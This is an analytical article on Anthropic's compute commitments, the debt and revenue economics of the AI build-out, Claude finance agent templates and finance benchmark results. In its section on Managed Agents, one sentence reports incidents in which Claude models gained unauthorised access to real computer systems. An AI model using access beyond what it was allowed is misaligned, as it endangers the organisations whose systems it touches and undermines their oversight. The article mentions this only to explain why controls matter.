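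### Commitments of $901 billion

By November 2026 Anthropic was committing to far more spending than it had a year earlier. In November 2025 it announced plans to spend $50 billion on American AI infrastructure. An early, confidential version of the prospectus contained plans to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, largely under contracts Anthropic could not cancel, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), a Reuters story from September. The amended prospectus of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The three figures are not directly comparable because they cover different periods and kinds of spending. The $900.9 billion also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under contracts without a fixed amount, as National Law Review noted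 before the final amendment.

On 13 November, at an investor event before the listing, Amodei told Dimon that compute was "the deepest business dilemma that the company faces". He described it much as he had in February and again warned that with too much compute "you can financially overextend yourself". He said the company could "soften" the bet by keeping strong gross margins and plenty of cash, and that paying for compute was one of the main reasons for going public.

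The timing of the payments matters more than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. That leaves about $381 billion due from October 2027 to December 2030, or $117 billion a year. The remaining $449 billion averages $30 billion a year over the fifteen years to 2045.

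By a rough calculation, if revenue stopped growing at $81 billion a year and cash costs other than compute stayed near their third-quarter level of about $22 billion a year, Anthropic would be about $12 billion short in the year to September 2027. It would then be $58 billion short each year, and by the end of 2030 it would have used up about $200 billion. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026). Observer reports that it expected about $85 billion more from the listing and a private sale of shares to business partners. Together, these would just about cover the shortfall. Without the new shares, Anthropic would run out of money in late 2029, or sooner if revenue also fell by a fifth.

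By this measure, Anthropic has stayed fairly close to the caution Amodei described. A company that had ordered $1 trillion a year would fail at once if its revenue stopped growing, whereas Anthropic could keep paying for about four years, which would give it time to renegotiate. Zero growth also seems a pessimistic assumption for a company whose run-rate revenue had just risen by 14% in a month. But Amodei has not said what his 10th percentile scenario is, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has followed his rule. Its margin for error also depends heavily on money from new shareholders.

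His criticism of rivals has held up less well, because Anthropic now needs roughly the revenue he used as an example of overreach. In December 2025 he said that a company could overextend itself by signing so many deals that it needed to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent about 59% of its revenue on compute and came close to breaking even. If that share stays the same, paying $117 billion a year for compute will require revenue of about $200 billion. Anthropic does start from a much higher base than any AI company had when he said this, and it will reach $200 billion in early 2028 if its revenue doubles each year.

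Anthropic's contracts give it some flexibility. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. But it pays only as they deliver that capacity, so a late data centre delays the bill. From 2027, Anthropic can also leave one of its agreements with SpaceX on ninety days' notice, which protects it from having too much compute. SpaceX has the same right, according to its prospectus, so Anthropic could lose capacity when it most needs it, while compute is scarce.

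The largest commitment IBTimes UK lists is $161.2 billion to lease equipment from the chip company Broadcom. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes that convert into shares. *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the notes carry 9% interest, but that if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert them at 85% of the market price. This lets Anthropic put off paying cash when sales disappoint, but its debt becomes more expensive and Broadcom can get a larger share of the company. Amodei had said in December that Anthropic did some deals in which suppliers finance their customer, though on a smaller scale than others. Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia were among the partners in the $26 billion private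 share sale.

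## The sceptics' case: the revenue needed to repay the spending

Anthropic's suppliers are counting on every dollar it has promised to pay for computing power to cover the cost of what they build. The best sceptical argument is consistent with nearly everything Dimon said about the usefulness of AI. A useful technology is still a bad investment if companies build more of it than customers will pay for, if the equipment becomes obsolete too quickly, or if competition passes the gains on to customers.

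*AI bubble will burst unless businesses can grow 25 times*, a City AM column from autumn 2025, lists canals, railways, bicycles, cars and telecoms as earlier technologies that attracted too much investment. Society benefited from each technology and from the overinvestment, which made it cheaper, but most of the investors did much worse. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech on 16 November 2026 that even if AI vastly improves productivity, investors may not see returns as soon or as large as they expect (quoted in Richter, 2026, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*).

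### What $1 trillion has to earn

An investor who puts up $1 trillion and wants 10% a year has to recover both the money and the return before the assets wear out. The sum works like a fixed-rate mortgage:

annual cash = investment × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the return and n is the life of the assets in years. Assets that last five years have to produce about $264 billion of cash a year, and assets that last fifteen years about $131 billion. Cash is revenue minus electricity, staff and other running costs. If, for illustration, half of revenue is left after those costs, the owner needs revenue of about $530 billion a year in the five-year case and $260 billion in the fifteen-year case.

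| Life of the assets | Cash needed per year | Revenue needed if 30% remains as cash | If 50% remains | If 70% remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $315 billion | $1,050 billion | $630 billion | $450 billion |
| 5 years | $264 billion | $880 billion | $530 billion | $380 billion |
| 10 years | $163 billion | $540 billion | $330 billion | $230 billion |
| 15 years | $131 billion | $440 billion | $260 billion | $190 billion |
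| For ever | $100 billion | $330 billion | $200 billion | $140 billion |

Repaying $1 trillion of spending requires anywhere from $140 billion to more than $1 trillion of revenue a year, depending on the asset life and margin assumed. Any single figure relies on both assumptions, even if they are unstated.

Real data centres combine short-lived and long-lived assets. AI chips make up about half the cost, according to a May review of company results by J.P. Morgan Asset Management (2026). The consultancy McKinsey assumes that owners replace the chips every four years, according to a note in MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025). If everything else lasts fifteen years, $1 trillion of spending has to produce about $223 billion of cash a year, or about $450 billion of revenue if half of it remains as cash. Fifteen years is a generous assumption, because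 the other assets include memory and networking equipment as well as buildings.

Nobody knows yet how long the chips will earn money. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, the finance scholar Stefan Hepp writes that faster chips displace existing ones every two or three years, and that used chips have no established price. But older chips can still run smaller models, and customers will pay for them while computing power is scarce. Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term capacity in the summer of 2026. In a glut, customers could insist on the newest chips, which do more work for the same electricity, and the old ones would lose their value much sooner. Overbuilding would therefore hurt investors both by creating excess capacity and by shortening the equipment's useful life.

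Sceptics' revenue estimates can also be wrong. In 2025 the hedge-fund manager Harris Kupperman estimated that data centres built that year, at a cost of about $400 billion, would depreciate by $40 billion a year while bringing in only $15 billion to $20 billion in annual revenue (Fortune, 2025). His depreciation figure implies a ten-year life, which was a generous assumption, but his revenue figure was soon out of date. By October 2026 Anthropic's run-rate revenue alone was about four times as high, although the builders were also spending much more by then.

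### Why the published estimates differ

Panmure Liberum, a London investment bank, calculated in May 2026 that the hyperscalers' spending makes sense only if they eventually find an extra $2 trillion to $5 trillion of revenue a year. Lichtenberg, who reported the range in his article on Dimon's "exuberance" remark, doesn't give the asset life or profit margin behind it. Panmure's strategist Joachim Klement concluded that AI was in a bubble, but he thought the bubble could last another year or two and that investors might not want to sell yet.

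JPMorgan's analysts had published a much lower figure in November 2025. They estimated that a 10% return on the AI investment they modelled through 2030 would require about $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. They compared this to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. They said their biggest fear was "a repeat of the telecom and fiber buildout experience", in which revenue grew too slowly to justify further investment. In January 2026, J.P. Morgan Asset Management repeated the $650 billion figure but described it as the revenue needed for a return on "current" AI investments. The analysts' figure covers the AI investment modelled through 2030, which is a far larger sum. InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025) put the whole build-out at $5 trillion.

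Annual revenue of $650 billion looks too low to earn a 10% return on $5 trillion. The return alone would take $500 billion a year, leaving $150 billion for electricity, staff, taxes and replacing worn-out chips. That is implausibly little unless the analysts modelled an investment much smaller than $5 trillion.

Changing the assumptions one at a time closes most of the gap with Panmure. Revenue of $650 billion that yields $500 billion in cash implies a margin of 77%. If half the assets last four years and half last fifteen, the cash needed rises to $1.1 trillion, and the revenue needed at the same margin rises to about $1.5 trillion. If the margin also falls to 50%, the revenue needed is about $2.2 trillion, or roughly 2% of the world's economic output. This is within Panmure's range, and the calculation does not depend on how useful AI is.

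The upper end of the range is harder to reach this way, but another common method produces it. The consultancy Bain, quoted by SemiWiki, estimated from the share of revenue that cloud companies can sustainably invest that $500 billion of capital expenditure a year corresponds to $2 trillion of revenue. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, which corresponds to about $4.7 trillion of revenue at Bain's ratio. But that ratio reflects how cloud companies have normally operated, not the minimum revenue investors need for a 10% return, and a company can invest a larger share of its revenue for some years during a building boom.

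The most reasonable estimate of the revenue needed for the whole programme is therefore $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion. That revenue is not needed until the programme is complete, in the early 2030s. Some of it will not come from selling AI. Meta, for example, builds data centres mainly for its own use and earns money from them by selling more advertisements.

### Who captures the gains

Chip companies are the clearest winners so far. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's May review found that their earnings per share rose 97% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the hyperscalers' rose 8%. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, kept 66% of its revenue as operating profit. About 26% of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure became profit for Nvidia.

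Some of the spending doesn't buy more computing power. Microsoft attributed about 13% of its planned capital expenditure to higher component prices. These raise the revenue needed to repay a data centre without increasing its output, so part of what customers pay for AI goes to cover the higher prices of chips and memory.

The hyperscalers are trying to keep more of the money by designing their own chips. Amazon and Microsoft say their latest chips produce at least 30% more text per dollar than an Nvidia chip. But if every large builder cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. Customers are also trying to spend less. In June 2026 Continuum Economics' *AI Boom and Bust?* noted that Walmart and Uber had scaled back AI projects because of rising costs. In July, according to Hepp, a Chinese laboratory released a free model that came close to the leading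 American ones.

Amodei expects margins to last because only a few companies make the best models. He may be right about Anthropic but wrong about the industry. An AI company's high margins do not help a data-centre owner who has agreed to a low rent, and high rents reduce those margins. Profit goes to whoever supplies what is scarce. In 2026 chips and computing power were scarce, which benefited the chip makers and, to a lesser degree, the builders. Several more years of construction at this pace would probably end both shortages and leave customers in the strongest position.

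### JPMorgan's reply, and the growth of debt

JPMorgan Global Research answered the sceptics in its June 2026 midyear outlook, raising its estimate of global AI capital expenditure through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. Estrada reports that it argued the largest builders were profitable, debt markets were holding up and the cycle would continue. It also thought companies were choosing to borrow while credit was cheap and could reduce their debts later.

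Profits from other businesses do protect the companies building data centres. Many of the telecoms companies that failed after 2000 had no other business to fall back on, whereas Google and Microsoft could write off a large part of their data centres and survive. But a company can survive without earning a return on its investment. Google, for example, could cover its losses with advertising profits.

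The outlook also cited cases in which spending $15 million on a megawatt of data-centre capacity raised a company's market value by $25 million. This is weak evidence against a bubble, because share prices rise ahead of earnings in a bubble.

The bank also expected the hyperscalers to spend $1.1 trillion in 2027, about $200 billion more than it expected them to generate in operating cash. Bank of America later forecast a shortfall of $163 billion for the same year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

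JPMorgan expected borrowing to cover $4.1 trillion of the build-out, about three quarters of the total cost. It raised its estimate for investment-grade bonds, which financially strong companies issue, from $1.5 trillion over five years in November 2025 to more than $2.1 trillion in June 2026. Loans for individual projects covered more than 85% of the cost on average. If a developer borrows $850 million to build a $1 billion data centre, a 15% fall in the data centre's value eliminates the developer's entire stake.

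Borrowing limits how long a data centre's owner can wait for returns, even though it does not change how much the data centre earns. A company that builds with its own cash can be as patient about returns as Dimon is. A borrower has to pay interest on fixed dates and refinance when the loan ends, so it may go bankrupt in a bad year even if the good years would have brought in enough to repay the debt.

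By autumn the hyperscalers had probably borrowed more than JPMorgan expected. Its June outlook forecast bond sales of about $250 billion for 2026, including those outside the United States. Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* put the total for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $370.7 billion by early November. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank expected a little over $305 billion for the full year. Some counts are lower because compilers include different currencies and kinds of debt. One range in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) starts at $228 billion.

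Lenders were still willing, but they had become choosier. Investors ordered nearly five dollars of hyperscaler bonds for every dollar offered in February 2026, but less than two in July, according to figures from Apollo's Torsten Slok in Fortune (2026). *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* (Jackson and Liu, 2026) found that technology companies used to borrow more cheaply than other strong companies but were paying more than them by August. In October the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record of about $3.25 a year for every $100. Yet a portfolio manager quoted by Reuters pointed out that investors were still ordering more bonds than the companies had for sale. JPMorgan was right that the debt markets would hold through 2026, though borrowers had to pay more.

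### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the demand for chips and data centres comes from companies that the sellers finance. Barr described this "circular financing" as hyperscalers and chip makers investing in smaller firms, which use the money to buy or rent computing power from those same investors. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that he put such investments at more than $100 billion. Though small for the investors, that amount is critical to the firms that receive it.

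Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but no one outside the industry has paid for anything. If the AI company later finds enough customers, the chip maker has made a sensible investment and won a large buyer. If it does not, the chip maker loses the value of its stake in the AI company and its future sales to it at the same time.

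Customers can also get a stake in their suppliers. AMD, Nvidia's rival, was so keen to supply OpenAI that it gave OpenAI the right to buy 10% of AMD at a penny a share, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Suppliers also guarantee their customers' sales. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy, until early 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, could not sell.

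Hepp describes a more elaborate case from June 2026. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a separate company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company uses Anthropic's lease payments to service the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall for the senior lenders, which made the loan cheaper. But Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying during an AI slump, when used chips would sell for little and Broadcom's own sales would be falling. Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers before the 2008 financial crisis, whose guarantees were weakest when lenders needed them.

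Central banks have tried to add up such promises, along with leases and purchase contracts. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven large companies, excluding debt on their balance sheets. The Bank of England included debt and reached just over $4 trillion for the hyperscalers, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). The European Central Bank found $4.5 trillion at eight companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*. The totals are mostly maximum amounts payable over many years, not forecasts of losses, and one company's commitment may be the revenue that another is counting on to meet its own.

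A collapse would not necessarily cause the banks to fail, either. Hepp estimated that even if AI-linked shares lost $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value, lenders would lose only $60 billion to $140 billion, and most of those losses would fall outside the banking system. Barr was also less worried about direct losses than about investors who had borrowed to buy shares and would have to sell quickly. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) cites the Federal Reserve as saying that large companies could absorb some of the losses of smaller ones.

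Circular financing matters more for measuring demand. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic passed an average of $59 of every $100 in revenue to cloud companies, so a bank's $100 payment to Anthropic appeared as $159 of revenue across the industry. OpenAI's customers covered only about half of its costs in that quarter. Investors paid for the rest, some of which appeared as revenue at cloud companies. Anthropic came close to breaking even, so its payments to suppliers came mostly from customers' money. The sceptics' complaint is therefore much stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic.

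### Results in late 2026, and what would settle the argument

Both sides could cite the builders' autumn results. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

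Revenue was growing quickly too. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Google's quarterly cloud revenue doubled over the year to $30.7 billion, and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48% to $33.2 billion. Their combined annualised cloud revenue was about $105 billion higher than a year earlier. Google and Microsoft plan to spend about $370 billion in 2026. Repaying that would take roughly $165 billion of extra annual revenue, assuming the mixed asset lives and 50% margin used above. Their cloud growth is not far short of the required amount, especially as some of the equipment serves Google's search engine and Microsoft's office software. This is the best evidence against the sceptics, although part of the new cloud revenue came from AI companies that were spending investors' money.

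Profits were less clear. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a 25% fall in net profit, to $26.2 billion, and its shares lost more than 12% the next day. But its net profit includes paper gains and losses on its stakes in other companies, so the fall alone is weak evidence about data centres. The weak free cash flow is harder to dismiss. It was $9.1 billion at Alphabet, less than analysts had expected, and it fell 27% at Microsoft, to $18.6 billion.

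OpenAI had a revenue run-rate of about $20 billion in November 2025, and Anthropic had one of about $9 billion at the end of that year. A year later their combined run-rate was roughly $131 billion, about four and a half times as much. That total excludes what Google, Microsoft and others earn from their own AI products. It is a fifth of the $650 billion in JPMorgan's estimate and a much smaller share of Panmure's range.

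A fair test would cover the data centres that companies are building now. The hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 and Bank of America's forecast for 2027 add up to about $1.9 trillion. If half the money goes into chips that last four years, half goes into assets that last fifteen, and the margin is 50%, investors need about $600 billion of additional revenue a year to get their money back, or about $850 billion to earn a 10% return. That money has to come from customers outside the industry, or from savings and extra advertising inside it.

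If revenue from that equipment passes $850 billion a year by about 2028, Dimon and JPMorgan's analysts will have been right about the investment as well as the technology. If it stays below $600 billion even though people use AI more than ever, the sceptics will have been right. If it falls between those figures, investors would make money, but less than they wanted. If OpenAI and Anthropic grow for another year as fast as they did in the last, their revenue alone would reach about $590 billion by late 2027. If it only doubles each year, it will reach $600 billion in early 2029, when the chips bought in 2026 will have perhaps a year of useful life left.

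How long the chips last could change these thresholds considerably. If chips from 2026 still rent for good prices in 2031, the revenue needed is lower, and the sceptics will have overestimated how fast the equipment ages. Falling share prices would not show whether the sceptics are right. A recovery in the hyperscalers' free cash flow would support the spending only if they were still building at a similar pace, because cash flow also recovers when companies stop building for lack of customers.

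## What Anthropic sells to financial firms and how its finance agents work

Finance was one of the first industries for which Anthropic made a dedicated product, Claude for Financial Services, which it launched on 15 July 2025. It was largely a bundle of things Anthropic already sold, combining its models with Claude Code, higher usage limits and help with setup. The main addition for finance was a set of connectors, which give Claude access to data from suppliers such as FactSet, Morningstar, PitchBook and S&P Global. An analyst could ask a question in ordinary language and follow links in the answer to the source documents. Anthropic also promised not to train its models on customers' data by default.

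In October 2025, Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services* introduced a version of Claude that works in a sidebar in Microsoft Excel, which analysts already use. It can read, change and build spreadsheets. Anthropic first released it to 1,000 test users. The company also added live market prices from LSEG, credit ratings from Moody's, and six skills, which are folders of instructions for standard jobs. One skill covers discounted cash flow models, which value a company by the cash it is expected to produce.

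The ten agent templates of 5 May 2026 combine these pieces. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* lists five for research and client work and five for finance and operations.

| Template | What it does |
|---|---|
| Pitch builder | Lists target companies, compares them with similar ones and drafts a pitchbook, the presentation a bank uses to win a deal |
| Meeting preparer | Writes briefings on clients before calls |
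| Earnings reviewer | Reads companies' results, updates financial models and flags important changes |
| Model builder | Builds and maintains financial models |
| Market researcher | Follows industries and companies, and flags items for credit and risk review |
| Valuation reviewer | Checks valuations against similar companies, accepted methods and the firm's own standards |
| General ledger reconciler | Reconciles the main accounts and checks the value of a fund's assets against the official records |
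| Month-end closer | Works through the closing checklist, prepares journal entries and writes reports |
| Statement auditor | Checks that financial statements are consistent, complete and ready for audit |
| KYC screener | Reviews documents for "know your customer" identity checks and prepares problem cases for compliance staff |

In their accounts of the launch, Quartz mentions drafting credit memos and Tauschek and Lang mention insurance claims, but Anthropic has no separate template for either.

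Around the end of October 2026, Anthropic extended its finance products to consumers, the market Dimon was unsure about. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) reports that the new tools arrived nearly six months after similar ones in ChatGPT. Anthropic promised not to show ads or train its models on people's financial conversations. Without ads, Claude Personal Finance has to make money mainly from subscriptions, so it will be a fair test of whether consumers will pay for AI.

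### What a template contains

In May, all ten templates ran on an existing AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and each gave the model three things it needed for a particular job.

Skills are written instructions and background knowledge. For the pitch builder, these could explain how the bank chooses comparables, the similar companies whose market prices indicate what a target is worth. Connectors give the agent controlled access to data, such as the bank's own client records or share prices from a data supplier. Subagents are additional Claude models that the main agent calls on for parts of the job, such as selecting the comparables or checking the method.

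If a banker gives the pitch builder a list of possible takeover targets, the main agent follows the bank's procedure in the skills and fetches accounts and prices through the connectors. It has a subagent choose the comparables, then builds a spreadsheet from the results and drafts the slides.

Firms can rewrite the instructions to suit their own modelling conventions, risk policies and approval process. But much of a template is written procedure, and a bank or a rival AI company could write a similar one, so Anthropic's advantage has to come mainly from the quality of its models and the range of data they can access.

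Nicholas Lin told Axios that Anthropic wanted "to reduce the deployment cycle from months to days". That is plausible for the technical set-up, but a bank still has to add its own rules and test the results before relying on them, and a template shortens that work much less.

### Beside an analyst or on Anthropic's systems

An analyst can install a template as a plugin in Claude Code or in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating office work. The agent then uses the files and programs on the analyst's computer, and the analyst can question its work as it goes. Allianz is giving 50,000 Cowork accounts to underwriters and claims staff, according to AI4FIs.

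A firm's engineers can also set up the same template as a Claude Managed Agent, which runs on Anthropic's systems for hours at a time or on a nightly schedule. Anthropic provides secure storage for passwords, separate permissions for each tool, and an audit log where compliance staff can inspect every tool call and decision. These controls matter because an agent with access to a bank's systems can do serious damage. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

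Anthropic says that in both arrangements people review and approve the agent's work before anyone sends it to a client, files it or acts on it. But each firm can adapt the approval process, so the strength of this safeguard depends on the firm. Anthropic has also encouraged banks to give agents longer pieces of work. In June its head of banking told a New York conference that the future was agents operating autonomously alongside employees (Ni, 2026, *Stop prompting, start delegating*).

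### A valuation review of twelve companies

One demonstration at the briefing combined two of the templates. A fund accountant, whose job includes checking what a fund's investments are worth, asked for a valuation review of twelve portfolio companies. In AI4FIs' account, the review went as follows:

1. The valuation agent started a subagent for each company.
2. The twelve subagents worked on their valuations in parallel.
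3. They passed the results to the statement auditor, which made a final check that the figures agreed.
4. The finished work was then ready for the client.

Work passed from one agent to the next only after human approval. The accountant would have to approve the valuations before the statement auditor received them, and the finished report before it went to the client.

Errors can enter well before the first approval. A subagent could take a figure from the wrong year, or choose comparison companies that look similar but carry much more debt. It could also make a poor assumption, for example about the return investors want. Suppose a company will produce $100 million of cash next year, growing 3% a year after that. An investor who wants a 9% return would value it at about $1.67 billion, and one who wants 10% at about $1.43 billion. Both rates look reasonable, but the second valuation is 14%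 lower.

Running twelve reviews at once makes some errors more likely to get through. If each valuation has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the twelve is wrong. A mistake in the shared instructions may make all twelve wrong in the same way, and their agreement will then make the results look more reliable than they are.

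The statement auditor would catch only some of this. It can find a total that does not add up or a figure that differs between two documents, but it would miss a bad assumption that the subagents applied consistently. If the auditor runs on the same model as the subagents, it may also miss the same kinds of errors they do.

Running the agents in parallel produces the twelve valuations sooner, but the accountant who receives them together needs just as long to review them. The audit log helps to trace a mistake once someone suspects it, but reading all of it would use up much of the time saved. A sensible accountant would check the main assumptions for all twelve companies and recalculate a few valuations from scratch. Tauschek and Lang advise firms to decide who is accountable and which cases need human review before they use such agents widely.

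Anthropic also asked Claude to forecast the next week's energy prices. Claude read the news, collected data, tried several methods and compared its forecasts with actual prices. The company said this took two hours instead of three weeks, and that the forecasts beat the best published methods from the first week. The time saving is impressive, but the accuracy claim needs a longer test, because someone who tries several methods on the same past prices will usually find one that fits them well by luck.

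### Office programs, Moody's and FIS

The Excel sidebar became generally available in May, together with add-ins for PowerPoint and Word, and an Outlook add-in was to follow. In Excel, Claude can check formulas across linked workbooks and show how a result changes under different assumptions. It also keeps track of the work across programs, so an analyst who has built a model does not have to explain it again when making slides. The slides update automatically when the numbers change, which prevents copying errors but also removes a chance to catch a wrong number before it reaches the presentation.

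Claude had already been able to use Moody's credit ratings, and its data on more than 600 million companies, since October 2025. In May 2026, Moody's added an app that puts its own interactive tools inside Claude. The app uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other services.

FIS, which supplies technology to thousands of financial institutions, is building a more ambitious product with Anthropic, the Financial Crimes AI Agent. Banks must investigate payments that look like money laundering and report suspicious ones to the authorities. American institutions spend $35 billion to $40 billion a year on this work, according to The Paypers' *FIS and Anthropic deploy agentic AI for financial crimes*. The agent collects evidence from a bank's systems and compares the activity with known laundering patterns. It then presents the riskiest cases to a human investigator,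 according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic, FIS Developing Financial Crimes Agent* (2026).

FIS (2026) promised that the agent would cut investigations "from days to minutes", while Crowdfund Insider said hours to minutes. Both are forecasts for a product that was unfinished when FIS announced it on 4 May. Tauschek and Lang described the agent as live at two banks, BMO and Amalgamated Bank, but FIS's announcement said the banks were "in development" with it. FIS planned to offer it more widely in the second half of 2026. Public reports of the rollout seem to stop in May, so it is unclear whether FIS has kept to that timetable.

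FIS also expects fewer false alarms, which banks can measure easily, but missed cases are harder to find. If the agent ranks 1,000 alerts and investigators review only the top 100, they will soon notice if most of those are innocent, but they won't find a money launderer among the other 900 unless they check some of those too.

Anthropic's engineers are working inside FIS and teaching its staff to build more agents on their own. FIS next plans to use agents for credit decisions, fraud prevention and keeping depositors. Smaller banks could then get Claude through a supplier they already have, as Dimon expected.

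### The Finance Agent benchmark

To support its launch, Anthropic cited Claude Opus 4.7's score of 64.37% on Finance Agent, a benchmark from the testing company Vals AI that measures how well models research American companies' official filings. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) describes 537 questions at the level of an entry-level analyst, 337 of them in a private test set. One question is how the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. The model has to find two annual reports, add up three months of buybacks from each and calculate the change, a fall of 79%.

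TechRadar's *Anthropic rolls out a host of new AI agents* overstated Opus 4.7's lead when it called the model "far ahead" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 59.96%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 59.72%. The test had 337 questions, so chance alone can easily move a score by two or three points. DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, scored 60.39%.

The Decoder reported the first results in 2025. Anthropic's *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6* provides the early 2026 score below, and Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) and *Vals Index* (2026) provide the most recent scores.

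| Date | Leading model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first results | OpenAI o3 | 48.3% | Original |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | Original |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.7% | 1.1 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37% | 1.1 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% | 2 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% | 2.1 |

Changes between versions of the Vals AI index hide much of the progress. Eight days after the briefing, Vals AI switched its overall index to version 2, which has harder questions and stricter marking, with no credit for an answer that gets an essential fact wrong. Opus 4.7 scored only 51.51% on this version, 14 points below Gemini 4 Argon. The rise from October to November may not reflect any improvement, because the same models score higher on version 2.1. Claude Opus 5.5 gained nine points from the version change alone.

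Version 2 also has separate results for different kinds of work, which are more useful to a bank than the total. The best models scored about 85% on analysing earnings and 82% on general calculations, but 52% on comparables, 50% on the prices paid in earlier takeovers and 35% on financial modelling. The earnings reviewer therefore does work that AI already does well. The pitch builder, model builder and valuation reviewer depend on the weaker skills, so their output needs much more checking.

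Newer models do better on a separate test of building spreadsheets, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.4%. But on that test Vals AI gives partial credit for workbooks built from scratch, and in other tasks it gives the model a workbook to fill in. A client who receives a valuation with one wrong essential number would probably prefer the stricter marking of Finance Agent v2. The best model on that test got every detail right on only slightly more than half of the questions.

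A cheaper model is often nearly as good. On version 2, GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.9% at $0.10 a question, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.6% at $9.03. A bank that followed Barnum's advice to use the right model for each purpose could save almost 99% on such questions. But GLM 5.3 Flash was 19 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Vals AI's overall index, which covers finance, coding, law and tax.

### Is finance next after coding?

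A slide at the briefing read "Coding has changed forever. Finance is next", according to CNA. If finance were six to twelve months behind coding, it would be where coding was in May 2026 sometime between November 2026 and May 2027.

Test results support the order, with coding ahead of finance. Vals AI dropped a well-known coding test, SWE-Bench Verified, in August 2026 because models had nearly solved it, and moved to a much harder version of another coding test in September. It replaced its first finance test when the best score was only 64%. On the current tests, Claude Fable 5.2 averages 73% in finance and 78% in coding, but the tests differ in difficulty, so the five-point gap doesn't show how many months finance is behind.

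Adoption inside banks has followed the same order. At the briefing, Marco Argenti of Goldman Sachs described three waves: coding, then operational processes, then decision-making, where he expected the most growth. Anthropic also still sells coding tools to financial firms. The hedge fund Walleye Capital, for example, says all 400 of its staff use Claude Code.

Coding had an advantage because AI companies and their customers can run a program and find out within minutes whether it works. Account reconciliations are also easy to check, because the two sets of records either match or they don't. But nobody may know whether a valuation was right until someone buys the company. The ledger and month-end templates should therefore follow coding fairly quickly, and valuation and deal work more slowly.

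The evidence from November fits this. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 were using Claude. That shows little about how much each bank uses it, but Barclays puts 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, which is a large routine operation in Argenti's second wave. A lag of six to twelve months therefore looks about right for this kind of work, but too short for analysis that clients pay for and rely on.

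### Will software companies go bust?

Amodei told the audience that AI was making software cheaper to develop and that the software industry as a whole would grow. He did not know what would happen to companies that now sell subscription software, but thought some might "lose market value, go bankrupt, completely go bust".

Some software companies go bankrupt in most years, so the forecast as stated is almost certain to come true. Unusually frequent failures among companies whose products AI can replace would be more meaningful evidence. Share prices had already fallen before he spoke, but they reflect what investors expect rather than how many customers have left. Bankruptcies would take longer because many customers have multi-year contracts.

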